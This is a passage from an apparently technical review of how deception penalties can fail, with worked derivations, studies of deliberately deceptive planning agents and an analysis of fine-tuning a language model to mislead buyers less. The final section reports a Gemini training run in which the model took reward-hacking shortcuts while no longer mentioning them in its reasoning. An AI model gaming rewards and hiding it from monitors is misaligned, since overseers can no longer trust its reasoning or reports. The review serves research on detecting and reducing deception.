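The penalty also depends on whether one averages regret before or after discarding negative values. A seller who praises every good house and a fraction q of the bad ones gives a naive buyer an average regret of −3 + 3.5q. This is positive only when q exceeds 6/7, so a penalty on positive average regret would not apply to a seller who lies about up to six in seven bad houses. Calculating the penalty separately for each house would impose a penalty of 5λ for each lie.

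### Derivation: a belief-error penalty can cancel itself

Belief error leads to a less obvious problem. Let e(b) be the total distance between the listener's belief b and the truth. A designer might penalise the speaker at every step for increasing it. If the penalty also discounts the new error by γ, it is

F = −λ [γ e(b′) − e(b)]

where b′ is the belief after the step. Writing Φ(b) for −λ e(b) turns this into γΦ(b′) − Φ(b). Reinforcement learning researchers call a term of this form potential-based reward shaping. They use it to give an agent hints during training, for example by rewarding it for getting closer to a goal.

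Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding such a term to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that most of the terms cancel when one adds them up with discounting. After n steps, the total is

γⁿΦ(bₙ) − Φ(b₀)

If the interaction never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(b₀) remains. That term depends on the listener's initial belief, which the speaker cannot affect, so the penalty never makes an honest policy better than a deceptive one, however large λ is.

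Later rewards offset the penalty for lying about the bad house. Take λ = 2 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the buyer's belief stays at 0.89 forever after the lie. At the first step, the seller receives a penalty of 2 × (0.9 × 0.89 − 0.3) ≈ 1.00. At every later step, the error stays the same, but the formula treats the discounted error, 0.9 × 0.89, as an improvement on 0.89 and gives the seller a reward of 2 × (0.89 − 0.9 × 0.89) ≈ 0.18. The discounted value of these rewards is 1.60, so the seller's total is +0.60. A seller who says nothing or tells the truth also gets 0.60.

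The theorem treats Φ as a function of the state, so the state must include both the truth and the listener's belief. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the result to potentials calculated from the history of states, so storing the history instead of the belief doesn't avoid the problem. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee requires a fixed potential. It might not hold if developers kept retraining the program that estimates the listener's beliefs.

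In an interaction that ends after n steps, the speaker can change the final belief, so the term −λγⁿe(bₙ) remains and the penalty does discourage deception. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) treats this term as a fault because the agent's actions affect its final state, so the term can change the optimal policy. The usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to zero, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as necessary to preserve the optimal policy.

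That repair would be a mistake for a designer who wants less deception, because it would cancel the seller's whole penalty in the last step, just as the buyer leaves with a false belief. The repair is also optional: *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves the final potentials in place, though for a different purpose.

Even without the repair, discounting weakens the penalty in long interactions. With γ = 0.9, the final error counts for only 12% of its full value after 20 steps. A speaker that receives its reward early could therefore benefit from a lie it would not tell in a short conversation.

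Either of two small changes avoids the cancellation. The first leaves γ out of the brackets and penalises e(b′) − e(b). In the endless example, the seller's lie then incurs a penalty of 0.59λ at the first step, and nothing later offsets it. The second penalises the size of the error at every step, so the total penalty for a false belief grows the longer it lasts. This also penalises the speaker for errors the listener already had, but that part is another constant baseline. As with regret, the objective then rewards the speaker for correcting errors as well as for not causing them.

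Abdulhai and colleagues' misalignment score counts the final error of a finite conversation, so it does not cancel in this way.

### Learning to be ambiguous without a map

Lewis and Miller study deceptive agents in environments whose dynamics are unknown to the agent. They treat reward and deception as two objectives and combine them by placing a constraint on reward, as Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model does.

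That model needs a Q-function for every candidate goal. A planner with a map can calculate accurate Q-values everywhere. A model-free agent has no map and has to visit places to learn about them. If it learns each Q-function by practising honest trips to one goal, it gets to know the direct routes. An ambiguous path runs between those routes, through places the agent has rarely visited, so its Q-values there are unreliable. Lewis and Miller found that such an agent often chose moves that neither hid its goal nor brought the agent closer to it.

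Their solution, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), practises deceptive paths from the beginning. It has one sub-agent for each candidate goal. Each sub-agent is an actor-critic, in which one neural network, the actor, proposes actions and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. At every step:

- Each sub-agent proposes an action that suits its own goal.
- DEAM discards proposals that do too little for the real goal.
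- It calculates how uncertain the observer would be after each remaining action.
- It picks one at random, favouring those with higher entropy.
- All the sub-agents learn from the result, each using its own reward function.

DEAM includes a random choice because some critics produce much larger Q-values than others early in training. The large values distort the observer model's probabilities, so actions proposed by those critics' sub-agents appear to have higher entropy. If DEAM always took the highest-entropy action, it would keep choosing these sub-agents' proposals, which would earn them more reward and raise their Q-values further. DEAM therefore starts with a lot of randomness and reduces it as the critics improve.

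Choosing from a few proposals also lets DEAM work when there are infinitely many possible actions, such as every combination of speed and direction. But DEAM may miss the best deceptive action if no sub-agent proposes it.

Lewis and Miller tested DEAM on 40 grid problems (five maps with eight goal arrangements each) and on 32 problems with continuous movement, which used four of the same maps. On average, DEAM's paths were 1.1 times as long as the shortest route, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a map. Both agents kept the probability that the observer assigned to the real goal significantly lower than an honest agent did. DEAM's behaviour settled after about 70% of the training steps, while the ambiguity model's never did.

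In the pirate test on the grid maps, the pirate caught DEAM in 54.0% of runs, the honest agent in 64.5%, and the ambiguity model trained without a map in 79.5%. The badly trained deceptive agent therefore did worse than the honest one. The pirate caught DEAM about three percentage points less often than it caught the ambiguity model with a known map, but with 400 runs per agent, a gap this small could easily be chance.

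The constraint was hard to adjust. Loosening it made DEAM wander between the goals without reaching any, which kept the observer uncertain, so the deception score looked excellent. The older model showed the same effect on the continuous maps, where it seemed the most deceptive near the end of its path partly because it often failed to arrive. Lewis and Miller chose the tightest setting they tried, so in practice DEAM offers little control over how much reward to give up for deception.

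### Deception as a regulariser

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, by Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, assumes that the planner does know the environment. The planner works with occupancy measures. The occupancy x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Total reward is then the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a), and choosing a policy amounts to choosing a possible set of occupancies. Kim and colleagues define three kinds of deception by what the observer concludes, and give each a term with weight β:

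| Kind | What the observer should conclude | Term added to total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | Anything false about the goal | +β × squared distance from the best honest policy's occupancies |
| Targeted | One particular falsehood | −β × squared distance from a chosen set of occupancies |
| Equivocal | A real and a false goal are equally likely | −β × squared difference between visits to real and decoy goals |

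A separate constraint makes the agent visit its real goals often enough. Earlier work also treated equivocal deception as a constraint, requiring equal numbers of visits to the real and decoy goals. Kim and colleagues replaced this constraint with a penalty because exactly equal visits are impossible in some environments and a strict requirement can't be adjusted to produce slightly less deception.

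They prove an upper limit on how much reward each kind of deception can cost. The limit for equivocal deception follows from comparing two policies. Let R* be the best honest policy's reward and d* its difference between visits to real and decoy goals. Let R and d be the same quantities for the deceptive policy. The planner chose the deceptive policy because it scored at least as well with the penalty included, so

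R − βd² ≥ R* − βd*²

Rearranging gives R* − R ≤ β(d*² − d²), which is at most βd*². For example, suppose the best honest policy earns a reward of 100 and visits its real goal 8 times and the decoy twice. With β = 0.5, the deceptive policy loses at most 0.5 × (8 − 2)² = 18 of that reward. If the honest policy already visits both equally often, the deceptive policy loses nothing.

The limit for diversionary deception is much looser because it includes the term β / (1 − γ)². If an agent can earn 10 at every step and γ is 0.95, R* is 200. At β = 0.4, this term alone is 160, so the theorem allows the agent to lose at least 80% of its reward. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, agents using any of the three kinds of deception kept at least 98% of the best reward. The limit is correct, but it is too loose to help much in choosing β.

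The simulations used a network of five computers, some real and some decoys. Each computer's state was normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and it could wait, defend or reset. The observer used inverse reinforcement learning to work out which computers mattered and attacked the one that seemed most important.

Deception sacrificed little reward partly because of this set-up. A decoy's rewards were only 1% of a real computer's. In the scenario with one real computer and four decoys, the decoys supplied about 4% of the total reward, so the planner could make them behave strangely and lose little. Robbers have no such decoys and must spend their own time on detours.

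Kim and colleagues say that a higher β yields a more deceptive policy, but their results for diversionary deception do not improve steadily. The next table shows how many times in 100 runs an observer using a neural network attacked a real computer.

| β | One real computer, four decoys | Two real computers, three decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 28 |
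| 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 4 |

An observer guessing at random would find the one real computer 20 times. At β = 0.9, the observer found it 42 times, more often than the observer chose any single decoy. The policy therefore failed at diversionary deception in many of the runs, even though the weight on deception was more than twice the 0.4 that had worked perfectly.

The most likely reason is that the regulariser rewards occupancies that differ from the honest ones and doesn't measure what an observer believes. A policy can be very different from the honest ones and still reveal which computer matters. The diversionary objective is also harder to optimise than the other two, because a planner can get stuck at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Either way, a user of this method should test the policy against an actual observer instead of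 assuming that a large β makes it deceptive.

### Training a language model to mislead less

In October 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues used a measure of deception to make a language model less deceptive. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to play the seller in the house sale, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and another 2,400 for evaluation. Their main method was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards behaviour that earned more reward. Lower misalignment means less deception, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

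| Model | Task reward | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version from the developer | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered example dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained against deception only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, trained for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, trained against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

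KTO is another training method, which learns from examples labelled as good or bad.

PPO reduced misalignment from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49 to 0.11, a fall of 77.6%. It also reduced task reward from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the improvement came "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but the fall in reward is far larger than chance would explain. Scores vary widely between conversations, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26, yet even with only 100 conversations per model, the fall would be about four standard errors.

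A better defence is that honesty may not have caused the fall in task reward. The model trained with KTO for reward alone also scored 0.40, well below the 0.52 of the model it started from, so something about the training seems to have made it a worse seller even when nothing penalised deception. The model fine-tuned on filtered dialogues kept its full task reward while its misalignment fell to 0.25. This is the study's best evidence that a seller can become much less misleading without losing task reward, although this model did not achieve the study's headline reduction in misalignment.

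An honest seller should also expect to lose some visits. In the worked example, a seller who lies gets a visit for every house, and one who stops lying gets visits only for the 30% that are good. This fall in the seller's reward is an intended result of the training, so it is more useful to check whether the buyers who stayed away were right to do so. The task reward does not measure this because it does not distinguish good visits from bad ones.

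The paper is also unclear about PPO's training objective. The method section describes a reward that combines task success with a deception penalty, but the table labels the PPO model "min-deception". If the label is accurate, the reward only penalized deception and did not include winning visits. Only one KTO model was explicitly trained for both task success and low deception, and it scored almost the same as the one trained against deception alone.

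The 77.6% figure is hard to interpret because the scores were rescaled, and it does not imply that the seller tells 77.6% fewer lies. The possible raw scores are symmetric around zero, so if the rescaling was linear over that range, 0.5 means that the buyer's beliefs became neither more nor less accurate. The instruction-tuned model's 0.49 is then almost neutral, while PPO's 0.11 means that buyers ended up much better informed. On this reading, PPO trained the seller to inform buyers and not merely to avoid misleading them, as the derivations above would predict for a penalty with a constant baseline.

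Another reason for caution is that belief misalignment was used for both training and testing. It matched human ratings well, but that comparison used conversations by models that had not been trained to lower it. The seller could learn to lower the misalignment computed from the language model's estimates of the buyer's beliefs in ways that would not help a real buyer. Human ratings of the fine-tuned model's conversations would show whether this had happened.

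### Penalising a visible sign

A measure is most vulnerable to this problem when it scores a sign of deception rather than its effect. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 by taking a shortcut that breaks the rules, but loses λ if it mentions the shortcut, or 0.2 for the effort of hiding it. The agent gets 0 for behaving well, 1 − λ for taking the shortcut openly, and 0.8 for taking it silently. When λ is above 0.2, the agent hides the shortcut. Raising λ further never makes it behave well, because the hidden shortcut still earns 0.8.

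Google observed something similar in a real training run. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

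According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words, fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

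The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without any such penalty. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

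How easily a model learns to hide shortcuts may depend on how well it can control its written reasoning. In the forum comments that drew attention to these figures, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) notes that Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's.

The deception count and falsehood count that Abdulhai and colleagues compared with misalignment are also signs of deception. The support agent who dodged the question about the touchscreen had a deception count of zero, so training against that count would not have changed its behaviour, and might have taught an agent that lies outright to evade questions instead. Belief misalignment would have penalised the evasion, because it scores what the customer ended up believing. However, a trained speaker might learn to fool the judge that this measure relies on, and might fool Li and colleagues' verifier in the same way.
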